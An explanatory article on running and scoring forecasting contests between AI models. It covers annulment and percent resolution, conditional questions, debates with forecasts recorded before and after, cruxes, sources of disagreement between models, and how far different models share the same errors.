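Careful drafting prevents most disputes, but not all. When one arises, the resolver can force a yes or no, annul the question, or settle it somewhere in between, which is called percent resolution. Dreev, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, argues for percent resolution in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. If something happened partially or ambiguously, the resolver can decide that it counts as, say, 75% Yes.

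Under the Brier score, this rewards a forecast of the average settlement value. Write v for the value and p for the forecast. The expected score is

(p − average of v)² + variance of v,

and the forecaster controls only the first term. The best report is therefore not the probability of the event, unless the two happen to be the same.

Annulment also changes the best forecast, because only questions that aren't annulled are scored. Suppose each event has a 60% chance of happening, but the resolver annuls 30% of the questions where it happens. Of every 100 questions, on average 42 resolve Yes and 40 resolve No, so the best forecast is 42/82, or about 51%.

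To compare the rules, suppose an event again has a 60% chance of happening. In 30% of the cases where it happens, the evidence is too unclear to prove it. If it doesn't happen, everyone can tell.

| What the resolver does with murky cases | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Counts them as Yes | 60% |
| Settles them at 75% | 55.5% |
| Annuls them | 51% |
| Settles them at 50% | 51% |
| Counts them as No | 42% |

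If the question doesn't state how unclear cases will be settled, model A may report 60% and model B 42% even though both assign the same probabilities to what will happen, because their forecasts assume different rules. If an unclear case then comes up, A gets the better score if the organiser settles it as Yes, and B does if it is settled as No. The organiser will have seen both forecasts by then, and even an honest organiser will find it hard not to notice who benefits. The losing developer will certainly notice. If the question includes the rule from the start, both models can take it into account.

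### Annulling or forcing an answer

Percent resolution reduces the effect of luck on scores. The best forecast is 55.5% whether the resolver randomly calls three in four murky cases Yes or settles them all at 75%. But that forecast's expected Brier score is 0.247 with random calls and 0.213 with percentages, because percentages remove the resolver's random choice from the score. Percent resolution also gives forecasters more to dispute, since it is fairly easy to say whether something happened and much harder to explain why it counts as 75% and not 60%.

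Whether to force an answer or annul depends on how often the resolver is likely to be right. If model A forecasts 70%, model B forecasts 40% and the true probability is 70%, a resolver who reverses a fraction e of the answers gives A an expected Brier lead of 0.09 − 0.24e. This is positive as long as the resolver is right more than 62.5% of the time. Below that, forcing an answer favours B, whose forecast is closer to 50%, and annulling is fairer. The break-even point differs for other pairs of forecasts, but a resolver who answers at random always favours whichever model is closer to 50%.

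A bettor can use annulment to cheat, even though it seems neutral because everyone gets their money back. In dreev's example, someone opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens arrive, the bettor wins. If they don't, the bettor points out that nobody specified extraterrestrial aliens and suggests that annulling the market would be fairest.

A real case on Manifold came close to this, according to a commenter on the same post. A market on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election had no way to add Kamala Harris after Joe Biden withdrew, and the moderators eventually decided to annul it only if Harris won. From then on, a bet on Donald Trump would pay out if he won and be refunded if Harris did, so its price should have risen towards 100% whatever his chances were.

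According to dreev's rule of thumb, annulment may be fair if it is equally likely whichever way the question would have resolved. In that case, the resolver annuls the same share of Yes and No cases, so the best forecast is still the event's probability. A modest imbalance shifts the best forecast only slightly. Metaculus annulled about 9% of the questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament. Even if all of them would have resolved Yes, the best forecast for a typical 50% question would have been 45%.

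Besides introducing bias, annulling a question takes back the profits of traders who correctly predicted a price movement and had already sold. People also have less reason to research a question that may be annulled, and a bettor who spots an ambiguity can bet on the long shot, planning to demand a refund if it loses.

In a contest with hundreds of questions, these drawbacks are small, and annulling the worst few questions is usually the simplest solution. But annulling a single large bet discards the entire result, so two sides who expect unclear evidence would do better to agree on percent resolution or a tie-breaking source.

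Every contest needs a way to end disputes. Metaculus's competition rules leave the final resolution to its staff. If the staff later discover a mistake, they can correct the question, but their general policy is not to change prizes or placements already announced. This is hard on anyone who lost because of the mistake, but it allows rankings to become final.

### When the condition is never met

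In 2023, the racehorse Forte was withdrawn from the Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. Commenters on dreev's post disagreed about how a market on whether he would win should have resolved. One thought the answer was plainly No, since he didn't win. Another would have annulled the market, as is common for horse-racing bets when a horse doesn't run. Both rules are reasonable, but they define different questions. If a horse has a 90% chance of running and a 30% chance of winning if it runs, the right forecast is 27% under the first rule and 30% under the second.

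Annulling a conditional question is correct when its condition fails. If an organiser asks how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election, and scores the forecast only if they win, the best report is the probability of a crash given a Democratic win. That is what the question asks for. Annulment may well be correlated with whether a crash happens, but here that doesn't distort the best report.

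Conditional questions produce less data because they can be scored only if their conditions are met. If each condition has a 10% chance, 1,000 questions produce only about 100 scores. Models may also have trouble with the format. According to Astral Codex Ten, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, seemingly because they didn't fully understand the conditional ones. Even a perfect conditional forecast doesn't show causation. For example, a bad economy might both help the Democrats win and make a crash more likely, without their win causing the crash.

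Refunds distort forecasts when the forecasts themselves decide whether the condition is met. Dreev imagines someone who asks a market whether they would be happy with Apple's VR headset and will buy it only if the market is optimistic. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% has no reason to say so. If the trader pushes the price down and the person doesn't buy, the bet is void and the trader makes no profit. If others push the price back up and the person buys the headset and loves it, the trader loses. Pessimists therefore stay away, and the price is too high.

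If a market conditional on someone buying a headset settles at its final price when they don't buy it, a trader could push the price to 1% to discourage the purchase, then collect at that price. Dreev thinks few traders would risk this, because the person might buy the headset anyway. The organiser of a contest between models can avoid the problem by ensuring that nobody uses the forecasts to decide whether to meet the condition.

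A void clause can unintentionally favour one side. The bet on programmers' jobs described earlier is void if the Bureau of Labor Statistics redefines the occupation and publishes no comparable figure. A statistical office is more likely to merge an occupation with another once few people work in it, so the bet is slightly more likely to be void if programmers do lose their jobs. Before signing, the side betting on job losses should ask for a fallback, such as the employment figure for the merged occupation, or accept the clause only at better odds.

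## Debates with forecasts recorded before and after

In the contests and bets described so far, each model made its forecast without reading its rival's. In a debate, the models exchange arguments and can change their forecasts. This improves the forecasts if the models correct each other's mistakes, but worsens them if one model persuades the other to abandon a good forecast. An organiser can check whether the forecasts improved by recording them before and after the debate and scoring both sets against the outcome.

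### The protocol

1. Each model reads the question and its resolution criteria, then commits to a probability and a written explanation.
2. The organiser reveals both entries, and the models exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Each model commits to a second probability, which the other can't see.
4. When the question resolves, the organiser scores the forecasts from both rounds.

The gain from the debate is the first Brier score minus the second, so a positive gain means that the forecast improved. Suppose model A starts at 70% and model B at 40%, B argues well, and the event then happens:

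| | Before | After | Brier before | Brier after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.42 | −0.33 |
| Model B | 40% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 |

Both forecasts got worse, although the debate would look like a success to anyone who read only the transcript, because the gap between the models shrank from 30 points to 5. One question proves little, however. If the event really had a 30% chance, both models were right to lower their forecasts and were unlucky. Over many questions like this one, the debate would improve the average score if the events happened less than about 49% of the time.

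Both models ended below 40%, outside the range of their starting forecasts. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that this happens with some families of language models. It can't happen in classical theories of opinion, where people move towards a weighted average of each other's views. Moving outside the range can be correct. If two models start at 50% and each reaches 70% from unrelated evidence, the combined evidence justifies about 84%.

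Part of any gain may be unrelated to the arguments. If A and B had both moved to 55%, the midpoint of their original forecasts, their average Brier score would have improved by 0.0225 whatever the outcome. The organiser should therefore compare the average forecasts from before and after the debate.

A model may also change its answer just because it is asked again. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) describes a study by Hao and colleagues that controlled for this by comparing models that reconsidered alone, saw only the other models' positions, or saw the others' full reasoning. Reconsidering alone is an important baseline, since *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found that both debaters were more accurate after a debate than after reflecting on their own answers in only 9 of 21 settings.

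A debate also needs a rule for answers that the software can't read. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) collects probabilities from every agent in every round and replaces unreadable answers with equal probabilities. This would be a mistake when measuring a gain. A model that stayed at 90% but formatted its second answer badly would appear to have dropped to 50%, which would worsen its Brier score by 0.24 if the event happens. It is better to ask again, or to drop the question from both rounds.

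### Debates that a judge decides

In many debates between models, two models argue for different answers, and a person or another model picks the winner without waiting for the question to resolve. This takes minutes instead of months, and it works for questions that will never resolve.

However, a verdict rewards persuasion. In the example above, a judge who liked B's arguments would declare B the winner, although B talked A out of the better forecast and finished with the worst score. A verdict also ignores confidence, since a debater who puts its side's chance at 55% gets the same reward for winning as one who puts it at 95%. Often a debater doesn't hold the view it argues for, because the prompt assigned it. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, note that earlier research found that eloquent but wrong arguments can prevail, and that model judges favour long answers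 and answers in certain positions.

A judge can still be useful when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Qian, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. Results on other tasks were mixed. A forecasting contest in which everyone gets the same news file looks more like those other tasks.

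It is also hard to tell how much of a judged result comes from the debate. In the cultural alignment study, the judge's final answers beat self-reflection in 20 of 21 settings, far more often than the debaters' own answers did. The judge was a larger model that scored 79.2% by itself, so it may have supplied some of the knowledge, although the paper attributes most of the improvement to the debate. An organiser using a judge can have it record a probability before and after reading the debate, and score both.

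### A trial on 202 forecasting questions

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran nearly this protocol on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. The questions had already resolved, but they report that the models' training data ended before the questions were published. Three models forecast each question, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. In half the conditions every model got the same background information, and in the other half each got a different part of it.

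Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, where lower is better:

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

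An improvement of 0.020 is small, similar to raising the probability of the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The p-value of 0.017 is the lowest of four, and a standard correction for four tests would raise it to about 0.07. Given how much the change varied between questions, an experiment would need about 270 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

The gain in the mixed groups can't come from pooling alone, because the group's forecast was already a median in the first round. A second attempt by itself is also unlikely to explain the gain. Schneider and Schramm had no condition in which models merely reconsidered their forecasts, but the groups with three copies of one model also got a second attempt and didn't improve.

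The study couldn't show whether models benefit from sharing facts. The background information came from summaries of comments on Metaculus, and it didn't significantly improve even the first forecasts, so there was little of value to share. Other work suggests that models are bad at sharing facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a test of 15 models in which groups with the facts divided among them were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

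### Why a debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer an explanation for why copies of one model gain so little from debate. In their mathematical model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one is right 60% of the time. In each round, the agent reads all five agents' answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

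If all five agents start with these weights, three of the five answers are right on average. The new weights then average 6 and 4, which keeps the agent's average belief at 60%. Its belief rises to 70% if four answers are right and falls to 50% if only two are. The expected belief never changes, so the belief is what mathematicians call a martingale.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a brilliant argument for the right answer gets the same weight as a bad argument for the wrong one. The theorem therefore shows that counting answers can't make individual agents more accurate on average. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual language models respond to good arguments.

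In the experiments, five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. These are the average accuracies, with the best debate format for each model:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting accounts for all of the improvement, and debating first made the vote less accurate. This is probably because agents start to make the same mistakes after reading each other's answers, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. But Qwen did worse with debate entirely because of arithmetic, where it scored 99% by voting alone and 76% in the debate format shown in the table. On the other six benchmarks together, Qwen did about equally well with and without a debate, while Llama still did better without one.

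These were small models answering questions with fixed answers. In forecasting, the equivalent of a vote is the average or median of the first forecasts, and the trial by Schneider and Schramm suggests that a debate between different models can improve on it slightly.

### When models correct each other

Wu and colleagues studied correction in logic puzzles, where anyone can check whether an agent was right to change its answer. In each puzzle, some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. The agents work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each agent first assigns all the roles independently. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion they decide whether to revise that character's role. A vote decides the final answer.

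The set contains 1,800 puzzles with four to nine characters, and each experiment used 100 of them. Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents, the mix of models, the order and length of the discussion, puzzle difficulty, and whether agents could see each other's confidence. The agents' reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most. Discussion order and seeing each other's confidence made little difference, although 100 puzzles are too few to rule out effects of several percentage points.

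They also found that pressure from a majority made agents less likely to correct an error independently. Successful teams could overturn a wrong consensus, and valid reasoning was the best predictor of improvement. It isn't clear that this last finding carries over to forecasting. An agent can disprove a puzzle solution by showing that it contradicts a character's statement, but nobody can disprove a 70% forecast this way before the event, so confidence and the size of the majority may have more influence.

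Qian's experiment used 50 questions about political and social opinions, which have no correct answer. Groups of two or three models gave their positions, then replied to each other under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The groups contained copies of one model, three versions of GPT-5.6, or models from three different families.

The tone instruction had a large effect on the models' replies. Across groups, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model rated the replies without seeing these labels and mostly gave the same ratings. In hostile exchanges, pairs of different models reported mild disagreement 44% of the time, compared with 12% for pairs of identical models.

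The models rarely changed their answers. In the two-model debates, they switched answers in 4% to 5% of turns, and the rate was similar for identical and mixed pairs. Across all the debates, 92% to 97% of the models' final answers were the same as their first.

Qian could also read the probabilities that two of the models assigned to each answer. After an opponent's objection, the probability a model gave its existing answer changed by an average of 3 percentage points or less. In 46 of 55 cases, one of the two, Qwen3.8-27B, kept its conclusion but lowered its rating of its earlier reasoning from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

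A debate transcript is therefore a poor guide to whether a model changed position, which is a good reason to collect the second forecast separately. The resistance to changing position may be specific to opinion questions. A model has no new fact to consider when asked about its values, whereas an argument about an election can include a poll that the other model's forecast left out. A choice from a list also hides small changes, such as a move from 70% to 60%, that affect a Brier score.

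### Finding the crux

Debates would be more efficient if the models argued only about cruxes, the factual questions whose answers would change the position of one or both sides. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can name the cruxes in advance.

In one prompt, Reber and colleagues ask a model to script a debate between two imaginary forecasters, one who gives a high probability and another who gives a low one. Over three or four exchanges, the forecasters get more specific about where they disagree, and the model then lists the factual questions, or cruxes, that divide them. Each crux has to be a neutral yes-or-no question about the world. The researchers used this prompt and ten others to predict cruxes for 15 Metaculus questions, and five different prompts for 59 college basketball games.

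They compared these predictions with cruxes from actual forecasts. A model forecast each Metaculus question about 30 times and each game nine times. They then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the facts on which the two disagreed. For one game, a predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while the actual forecasts differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

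To compare the predicted cruxes with the actual disagreements, a program pooled up to 25 cruxes from each list and grouped equivalent ones. In the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. Shuffling the list labels at random gave 39.2%, so the predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than expected by chance. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% before shuffling and 70.9% after.

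Vague cruxes explain part of the shortfall. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific ones, the shortfall in the basketball games fell from 24.7 points to 16.4. On Metaculus, the predicting model also hadn't seen the search results that the forecasters used, but in the basketball games it had the same scouting reports as the forecasters and still did badly.

Reber and colleagues pooled the answers from all eleven prompts, so their result doesn't show that scripted debates are worse than other prompts. They also counted every crux equally, so it doesn't show that the missed cruxes were important. A disagreement about turnovers, for example, may barely affect a forecast. For a debate between models A and B, it still seems sensible to extract the cruxes from the explanations they committed to in the first round, instead of asking either model to guess them beforehand.

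### A bet on the crux

A crux that settles early can show who is right about part of a disagreement long before the main question resolves. Suppose A gives a US recession within two years a 70% chance and B gives it 40%. The proposed crux is whether investment in AI data centres will fall in the next six months. The organiser asks each model for the chance of such a fall, and for the chance of a recession with and without one:

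| | Chance of a fall | Recession if it falls | Recession if it doesn't | Recession overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For A, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The models agree about what a fall would mean for the economy, so the whole gap between their forecasts comes from the crux, which is whether the fall will happen.

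The two models can bet on it with the truthful rule described earlier, which sets the price at the midpoint of their forecasts and the number of contracts equal to the gap between them. A buys 0.6 of a contract at 50 cents, and each model expects to gain 18 cents by its own forecast. Each would expect to gain only 4.5 cents from a bet on the recession itself, which would take two years to settle.

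Once the crux resolves, both models should forecast an 80% chance of recession if investment fell, or 30% if it didn't. If investment fell and B stays at 40%, its stated reasons didn't determine its forecast. A could win the bet and still be wrong about the recession, because both models' numbers leave a 20% chance that it won't happen.

Real cruxes are rarely this informative. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, had eight models propose one crux for each of 293 questions on Polymarket, to be settled within a 30-day window. They measured each crux by how far the market price of the main question moved when the crux was settled. The underlying quantity is the value of information,

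H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀),

where p is the current probability of the main event, q is the chance that the crux resolves Yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the main event after a Yes and after a No. H measures uncertainty in bits and is highest, at 1, for a probability of 50%. By A's numbers, the data-centre crux is worth 0.13 bits.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to moving a price from 50% to about 57%. Picking a moment at random averaged 0.007 bits, or a move from 50% to about 55%, because prices move anyway. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random, even without correcting for the number of tests. The market price may also have moved for reasons unrelated to the crux. Still, when Dai and colleagues gave three other models the answers to Claude's cruxes, those models' average Brier score on the main questions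 improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

The usual checks on a bet's wording apply to cruxes, but the choice of event matters even more. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, one main question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits.

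## When two models' positions are a real disagreement

A crux is worth looking for only if two models disagree, and a pair of different numbers doesn't establish that. Model A might say 62% and model B 55% because each model's answers vary from run to run, because their prompts differ, or because they found different news. They might also weigh the same news differently, which is the only one of these reasons that would survive more runs, a neutral prompt and shared evidence. Each has its own test:

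| Why the answers differ | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Run both models many times | The gap between their averages is within the margin of error |
| Wording or an assigned position | Reword the question, and remove any role from the prompt | The gap shrinks or changes sign |
| Different information | Give each model the other's evidence | The gap follows the evidence |
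| Different reading of the same information | Use the same evidence and neutral wording, and average many runs | The gap remains |

### Ten runs each

Suppose A and B answer the same question ten times each. A averages 62%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, and B averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 9. The standard error of the gap is

√(8²/10 + 9²/10) = 3.8 points.

The gap of 7 points is 1.84 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of about two, so these runs don't establish a difference. If the models had the same long-run average, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The runs don't show that the models agree either, because the 95% interval for the gap goes from about −1 to 15 points. If the true gap is 7 points, about 24 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of establishing it.

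Comparing one run of each model is much less reliable. With these spreads, two models with the same average would differ by at least 7 points in 56% of such comparisons.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of this noise: deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, differences in search results, and small variations in computation that developers generally can't switch off. Ten runs on one saved file of search results leave out the variation from searching, so an organiser who wants to know how a model would do in practice should let it search afresh each time.

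An established gap can still be too small to matter. If A is exactly right and B is 7 percentage points off, A's expected lead on the Brier score is 0.005. Under the truthful betting rule described earlier, each side would expect to gain about a quarter of a cent.

### Rewording the question and removing the role

Running the same prompt more times can't show how its wording affects the forecast. A simple check is to also ask for the chance that the event won't happen. Suppose model A gives the event a 62% chance and model B gives it 55%. If A then gives a 45% chance that the event won't happen, that implies a 55% chance that it will. Rewording the question has moved A's forecast by 7 points, which is as large as the gap between A and B.

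When a question is asked in several wordings, the organiser should treat each wording as one observation, however many runs it has. Suppose the gap between A and B is 12, 9, 1, −2 and 10 points on five wordings. The average gap is 6 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. With only five wordings, it would have to be about 2.8 standard errors to establish a disagreement, so this gap isn't enough, even if each wording had ten runs.

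Assigning a model a position can affect its forecast much more than a change of wording does. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) argues from how language models work, without testing it, that a model produces likely continuations of its prompt and that adding a role to the prompt changes which continuations are likely. A model told to argue that a recession is coming may give it a 75% chance without having learned anything about the economy. To check whether the role affected the forecast, the organiser can remove it and ask again, or swap the two models' roles. If A argues for a recession at 75% and B against it at 45%, and after the swap B says 73% and A says 47%, nearly all of the gap came from the roles.

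Some developers give one model several personas, such as an optimist and a sceptic, and average the answers, hoping for the benefits of a varied crowd. Metaculus tried this twice on a small scale, with one informal bot in early 2025 and an unpublished experiment with a sample of 30, and found little or no improvement either time. A prize-winning developer in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament also considered multiple personas a mistake. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, since 30 is a very small sample.

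There is good reason to expect little from personas, though. If the optimist adds 10 points to a forecast and the sceptic subtracts 10, their average is the forecast the model would have made anyway. Personas can help only if they lead the model to consider something it would otherwise have missed. This seems to happen with people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which averaging two estimates from the same person helped more if the person reconsidered from a different premise, but still less than averaging estimates from different people.

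### Swapping the evidence

Suppose A forecasts 70% from the news it found and B forecasts 40% from its own. The organiser saves both sets of pages, gives each model the other's file in a fresh session, and averages enough runs to make noise negligible:

| | With A's file | With B's file |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 45% |
| Model B | 66% | 40% |

Changing the file moves the forecast by 25 or 26 points, while changing the model moves it by 4 or 5. So about 25 of the 30 points come from the difference in evidence, and the models hardly disagree when given the same file. If A had stayed at 68% with B's file and B at 42% with A's, nearly the whole gap would have come from the difference between the models.

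This test assumes that models respond sensibly to evidence, but they don't always. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models became less confident and less accurate when given irrelevant evidence, and responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. If B's file is full of irrelevant pages, those pages alone might change A's forecast. A useful control is to add irrelevant pages to A's own file and see whether its forecast changes by a similar amount.

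Models also learn things in training that an organiser cannot transfer between them. Paleka and colleagues point out that one model may have seen more human forecasts than another, even if their training data ends at about the same time. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking both models for the facts behind their forecasts and adding both lists to both files. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that multi-model evaluations report how much the models' evidence overlaps and how different the models are.

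### One transcript, seven readings

The clearest evidence that models read the same text differently comes from finance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which managers of large US companies answered analysts' questions. Seven inexpensive models, each from a different developer, scored every transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and integrity. The models had identical instructions and no access to search, and their sampling randomness was turned off.

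The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity. Surprisingly, the lowest correlation, 0.23, was on a measure with an explicit rule, the number of specific words (names, dates, amounts and so on) divided by the total number of words. The models may have miscounted rather than read the calls differently, because language models are often bad at counting words in a text of several thousand.

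Boustanifar and Mansouri also split the variation in scores into three parts of about equal size. The first came from the models agreeing that some calls should score higher than others, the second from some models consistently giving higher scores than others, and the third from models responding differently to particular calls. Only the third part is disagreement about a given company, and some of it may be noise between runs.

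Forecasters have fixed tendencies, so it helps to check whether the gap between two models on one question is larger than their usual gap. If A's probabilities are typically 7 points higher than B's, a 7-point gap on a recession question isn't evidence that they disagree about recessions in particular. They still disagree about how often things happen in general, and a score over many questions will settle that better than a bet on a recession.

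Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether a wide spread between models is a sign that a text is ambiguous. They looked at what happened after the calls and found that the spread did not significantly predict how far analysts' forecasts differed, how wrong they were, or how unsettled trading was. This is only moderately strong evidence that the spread doesn't reflect ambiguity, because analysts forecast profits while the models scored qualities such as integrity, so the two kinds of disagreement might be unrelated even if some calls were ambiguous. Still, it suggests that organisers shouldn't treat a wide spread between models as a measure of how uncertain informed people are.

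The models' stated confidence and reasons didn't help much either. Two models agreed no better when both reported high confidence, and they sometimes cited the same feature of the text to support opposite scores. Newer and stronger models disagreed less, but still substantially.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Agreement between models may be weak evidence that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. For example, the four models at the World Cup named the same favourite in 92% of matches, but that is reassuring only if they had separate reasons for their choices.

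*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly three models' forecasting errors correlate on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro read each question with its background and gave a probability, without searching. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

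Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models amount to a "single oracle with noise". But Spiro didn't measure the human range. He cites a 2014 article by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on averaging the judgements of small groups, and the range should be treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is right for the tasks in that article, it is probably the wrong comparison here.

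Both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, which raises the correlation between them even when the models have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters use separate evidence. Each gives an average of 70% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't, with a standard deviation of 20 points around those averages, and half of the events happen. Their errors have a correlation of 0.69 because both forecasts are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. People's forecasts on the same questions would probably show a high correlation too, if measured the same way.

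*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) offers a better comparison because people and models did the same task. They judged whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping the groups mentioned, such as men and women. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the closest possible match, the similarity of judgements was 0.39 among people and 0.86 among models. A majority vote improved accuracy from 55% to 61% for people and from 61% to 65% for models. So models seem to share more mistakes than people do, although spotting altered headlines is quite different from forecasting.

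### How many independent forecasters three models are worth

If n forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

times that of a single forecaster. The average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of 1/m, so the group is worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2.

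| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Spiro gives the effective number as about 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models, not three.

The number shows how much a plain average reduces random error. It doesn't show that the three models give the same forecasts. Spiro's published scores and correlations imply that any two of the models typically differed by 25 to 30 points on a question. Averaging all three would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, a useful improvement on the 0.161 of Claude, the best of them, but still far behind the Metaculus crowd's 0.084. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share. All three overestimated how often events happen, by 7 to 14 points, so their average was about 11 points too high.

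Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of the shared outcome by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different developers.

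A baseline that assumes models choose wrong answers at random is too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of why better models appear to share more errors.

Two models with different names can still give the same answers. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. They also found that shared mistakes led models acting as judges to overrate models weaker than themselves.

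Newer models differ in how much they add to a group. Aitchison and colleagues gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best group had two forecasts from a model they had trained themselves and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the group's score by 1.7 points, even though Grok 4 was only third best by itself. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two made very similar forecasts. These differences are small and have no margins of error, and the researchers chose the best of 101 groups on the same questions they used to score it. Combining different models is reasonable, but it is too early to conclude that every group should include Grok.

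### Aumann's theorem and copies of one model

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't agree to disagree if they have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) states the theorem formally. If it is common knowledge between two such people that one assigns an event probability p and the other assigns it q, then p equals q.

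Common knowledge requires more than both people knowing that they disagree. Each person has to know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Two people with a common prior can disagree and both know it, as long as their probabilities aren't common knowledge.

Two models can reach agreement by exchanging forecasts, without showing each other their evidence. Suppose A and B both start at 50%. A finds evidence that takes it to 70%, and B finds unrelated evidence that takes it to 40%. Each can work out from the other's forecast how strong the other's evidence is. A's multiplies the odds by 7/3 and B's by 2/3, so both should now give odds of 14 to 9, or 61%. *The Complexity of Agreement* notes that in more complicated cases the two probably won't agree after the first exchange. Their revised forecasts then carry new information, and they can continue exchanging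 them until they match.

The theorem fits copies of one model only loosely, even though they have the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and so, it seems, the same prior. It assumes that each party's information determines one definite probability. Copies of A that read the same file and forecast 54% and 70% break that assumption, and the difference between their forecasts carries no information about the world. Treating it as information can make forecasts worse. If two copies both reach 70% from the same file and each treats the other's forecast as separate evidence, they will both move to 84%, when the file supports only 70%.

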